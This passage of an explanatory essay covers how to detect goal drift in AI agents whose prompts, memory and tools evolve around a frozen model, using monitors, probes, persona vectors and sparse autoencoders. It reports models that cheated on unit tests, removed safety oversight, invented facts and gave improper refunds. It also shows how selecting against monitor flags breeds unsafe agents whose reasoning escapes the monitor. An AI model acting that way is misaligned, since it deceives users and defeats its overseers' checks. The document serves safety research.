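OpenAI also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, based partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended on chains of thought, some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 1% of tasks and the monitor catches 80% of these cases, while Astra misbehaves in 0.8% and the monitor catches 50%. Flags would halve, from 0.8% of tasks to 0.4%, although misbehaviour fell by only a fifth.

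Later models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their computation through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine that they worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself, because other companies might take the technique further until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

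The shop's model stays frozen between rounds, but the shop may switch to a newer one. If it replaced Sol with Astra halfway through and the monitor then raised fewer flags, the shop couldn't assume that its harness had become safer.

Selection on the harness can also remove evidence that a monitor relies on. In the arithmetic market, charging for tokens roughly halved the length of answers. An optimiser that rewards short replies could similarly leave a monitor with little to read, even if the agent isn't concealing anything.

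A monitor can miss drift even when the agent's chain of thought is complete and honest. If the monitor judges the agent against the evolved instructions, an agent that follows a sentence in them about five-star ratings will look obedient, so the monitor needs the shop's original assignment. The chain of thought also may not show where a habit came from. An agent whose stored examples link angry messages to refunds may write "The customer is upset, so a refund is appropriate" without mentioning ratings, and this may be an accurate account of its reasoning.

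### When the monitor's verdict affects selection

If the shop rejects every variant that the monitor flags, the monitor becomes a safety gate and therefore part of fitness. Suppose that, of the shop's 100 variants, 60 are safe, 30 give improper refunds and mention ratings in their reasoning, and 10 give the same refunds without mentioning ratings. Variants that give improper refunds leave 20% more copies than safe ones. In each round, the monitor flags an unsafe variant 90% of the time if it mentions ratings and 10% of the time if it doesn't. It never flags a safe variant.

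Relative to the number of safe variants, the number of openly unsafe variants then changes by a factor of $1.2 \times 0.1 = 0.12$ each round, and the number of quietly unsafe ones by a factor of $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$.

| | Start | After 1 round | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe variants | 40% | 19% | 44% |
| Variants the monitor flags | 28% | 6% | 4% |
| Share of unsafe variants it flags | 70% | 30% | 10% |

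After one round, the monitor halves the share of unsafe variants. After twenty rounds, there are more unsafe variants than at the start, but the monitor raises far fewer flags.

As with the order-number exception, a variant's reasoning can leave out ratings without the variant hiding anything on purpose. The variant only has to inherit something that causes the omission, such as an instruction to be brief.

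Like the sealed tests, the monitor is more useful if the shop keeps it out of selection and uses it only to decide when to stop and investigate. However, if the shop scraps every flagged run and restarts until one finishes without flags, it is still selecting for reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag, though between runs instead of variants.

### Comparing activity inside a frozen model

A model represents each token it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer before producing the next token. When the harness evolves around a frozen model, the weights stay the same, so comparing them reveals nothing, but the activations can change because they depend on the text in the model's context.

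The shop would give the model the same customer message under the old and new harness and record the activations at the same token. It would also have to keep the reply identical up to that token, since different replies produce different activations even if the agent's tendencies haven't changed. Dabas and colleagues did this by writing each tool call themselves up to the critical setting, so that the model's next token determined whether drift occurred. The shop would also need a placebo, because any new text in the harness changes the activations somewhat.

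Companies that use a model over the internet usually can't see its activations. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a substitute that scores drift by how similar texts are. It recommends using this alongside internal methods, which it says give a finer-grained signal.

Activations also can't reveal a change that affects only code. If an optimiser deletes the 100-dollar limit from the refund tool but leaves the tool's description unchanged, the model reads the same text as before, so its activations are the same.

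### Probes, persona vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Researchers label some examples, such as chats that ended in a proper or an improper refund, and fit a formula that estimates the probability of an improper one:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf a + b)}}$$

Here $\mathbf a$ is the list of activations, and $\mathbf w$ and $b$ are the numbers that researchers fit to the labelled examples. The probe may detect something that merely accompanies improper refunds. For example, if most improper refunds in the examples went to angry customers, the probe may detect anger instead.

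A persona vector is a direction in a model's activation space that corresponds to a trait. Researchers can find the direction for leniency by telling the model to be lenient, then to be strict, and subtracting the average strict activations from the average lenient ones. They can then measure how far a new harness moves the activations in that direction.

Suppose each activation had only three numbers, and the averages were $(5, 3, 1)$ under lenient instructions and $(2, -1, 1)$ under strict ones. The direction is

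$$\mathbf v = (5,3,1) - (2,-1,1) = (3,4,0), \qquad \|\mathbf v\| = \sqrt{3^2+4^2+0^2} = 5$$

On the same chat, the old harness produces $(2, 1, 4)$ and the evolved one $(3, 3, 1)$, a difference of $(1, 2, -3)$. The projection of this difference onto the direction is

$$\frac{(1)(3) + (2)(4) + (-3)(0)}{5} = 2.2$$

The evolved harness has therefore moved the activations towards leniency by 44% of the distance between strict and lenient instructions. If a placebo produces $(2, 2, 1)$, its projection is 0.8, so only the remaining 1.4 can be attributed to the evolved text's specific content. The largest change, in the third number, doesn't affect the result, because the leniency direction has no component there. If that change reflected dishonesty, a team that measured only leniency would miss it.

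A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a trait in advance. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time:

$$\mathbf a \approx \mathbf c + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf d_i$$

Each $\mathbf d_i$ is a feature, $f_i$ is how active it is, and $\mathbf c$ is a constant. Most of the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

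### Persona features in fine-tuned models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code, and these copies then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to look for features that had become more active after fine-tuning. They then added each of these features to the original model's activations, or subtracted it from those of the fine-tuned copies, to see whether behaviour changed.

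Feature 10 was the most influential. The researchers named it "toxic persona" because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the set the researchers analysed.

Feature 10 was an earlier warning sign than behaviour. It became substantially more active in models fine-tuned on data that was only 5% bad, although these models still scored 0% on the test of misaligned behaviour. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

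An appendix on reward hacking covers a case closer to an optimiser selecting for a faulty score. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on unit tests, for example by skipping the tests or writing in the expected results. They also studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and did so about 80% of the time by the end of training. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but both had become more likely to answer confidently when a question needed a tool they didn't have, and to remove safety oversight when it got in the way of an objective. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also invented more facts.

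Feature 10 was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in a version trained on honest answers, but less active than in the models trained on bad advice. The researchers also found a feature linked to deception and one linked to descriptions of crimes. Adding either feature to the original GPT-4o worsened its results on all three tests.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also compares models before and after fine-tuning, and uses a language model to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning from readouts of the activations. In both studies the weights had changed, so researchers could give the two models the same text. When the model is frozen, the harness text differs instead, and a feature may respond to its wording. For example, an instruction never to deceive customers might activate the deception feature. Wang and colleagues left the system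 message out of their averages. A comparison of harnesses should similarly average only over words that both versions share, though the harness will still influence the activations at those words.

Persona features may be useful with a frozen model, because text alone can activate at least one of them. Feature 10 also responded strongly to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character.

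Finding an unknown problem would be harder. Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they were looking for and had questions that brought it out. A team that compared all 2.1 million features between two harnesses, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per feature, would get about 2,100 false alarms. Many more features would differ just because the new harness covered different topics.

### Memories that act like instructions

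The closest thing to a direct test on a frozen model comes from Dabas and colleagues, who looked inside Llama 3.3 70B while it filled in tool settings. They studied five biases, including haste and tolerance of risk. For each, they found a direction by giving the model explicit instructions to show the bias or its opposite. They then gave it the same tasks with no memories, neutral memories and biased memories, and calculated

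$$\pi_{\mathcal M} = \frac{(\mathbf a_{\mathcal M} - \mathbf a_{\varnothing})\cdot \mathbf v}{\|\mathbf v\|}$$

where $\mathbf a_{\mathcal M}$ is the activation with memories and $\mathbf a_{\varnothing}$ the activation without them. For all five biases, the biased memories moved activations further in the direction than the neutral ones did, and the gap widened in the middle and later layers. Anecdotes about a user's private life were affecting the model somewhat as explicit instructions would.

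The researchers then took 66 cases in which memories had changed the tool call and pushed the activations in the opposite direction. This restored the correct setting in 49 cases (74%). Dabas and colleagues conclude that the direction causally controls the drifted setting. The result shows that moving activations along this direction can correct the setting, but not that the memories changed the setting by the same route. A push towards caution might correct a careless setting whatever had caused it, as an instruction to be careful might. A more specific test would remove only the part of the shift that the memories had added.

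Biased memories also drew the model's attention away from the user's request and the tool's description. Attention here means the weight the model gives each earlier token when it computes the next one. Some of this came from shared words, and replacing them with synonyms reduced the excess rate of worse settings from 33.1% to 23.7%.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a frozen Qwen3-32B. They estimated the influence of each part of the prompt by combining attention weights with a measure of how sensitive the model's prediction was to those weights. The influence of retrieved memories stayed high through the layers, while the influence of extra instructions of the same length faded. This method estimates how much a memory influences the output but not whether the influence is harmful.

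Neither experiment involved a harness that had evolved to do a task better. Dabas and colleagues did use a form of selection, in which a language model revised each set of memories over four attempts and they kept the version that produced the most drift. Memories selected for task performance might leave a weaker trace, or one in a direction that nobody had thought to measure.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

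*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method for detecting concepts that a model hasn't written down. The lens measures how each activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which the researchers call its J-space.

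The model can use these concepts in several ways. For example, according to Anthropic, once "France" is active in Claude's J-space, Claude can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

The lens might reveal that an evolved agent's model was treating a chat as a test even if its chain of thought didn't mention testing. Researchers could also apply the lens to the same model under two harnesses. But Anthropic says the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. If giving refunds to angry customers has become equally automatic, the lens may show nothing unusual.

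### An experiment with planted drift

No published study seems to have tested probes, persona vectors or sparse autoencoders on an agent whose prompts, memory or code had changed through selection. Researchers could test them by deliberately introducing goal drift into such an agent and checking which methods detect it.

They would start with a model whose activations they can read, and build 80 versions of the shop's harness. Forty would contain one of four known problems, with ten versions for each: a sentence that makes ratings the goal, stored examples that link anger to refunds, the exception for customers who give an order number, or a refund tool with its limit removed. The other 40 would be clean, including placebos, neutral controls and evolved harnesses that had improved without side effects. Behavioural tests would confirm beforehand that each planted problem changed what the agent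 did.

Separate teams would then look for the problems without knowing which versions had them. One team would see only the text and code, another only the chains of thought, and a third only the activations. Each would set its threshold on practice cases so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of clean versions. If a team found 30 of the 40 problems, its true detection rate would probably lie between 60% and 86%. The altered refund tool would check the third team's results. If the recordings stop before the tool returns anything, the activations contain no trace of that change, so a team that found it more often than chance must be using some other clue.

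Drift that a person has planted may be easier to find than drift that selection has produced. A second trial should therefore use lineages that evolved under a faulty rating, and classify them as drifted or not by their behaviour on sealed tests. Reading text takes far fewer resources than recording activations, so the researchers should report how many drifted versions the first team passed but the third team caught.
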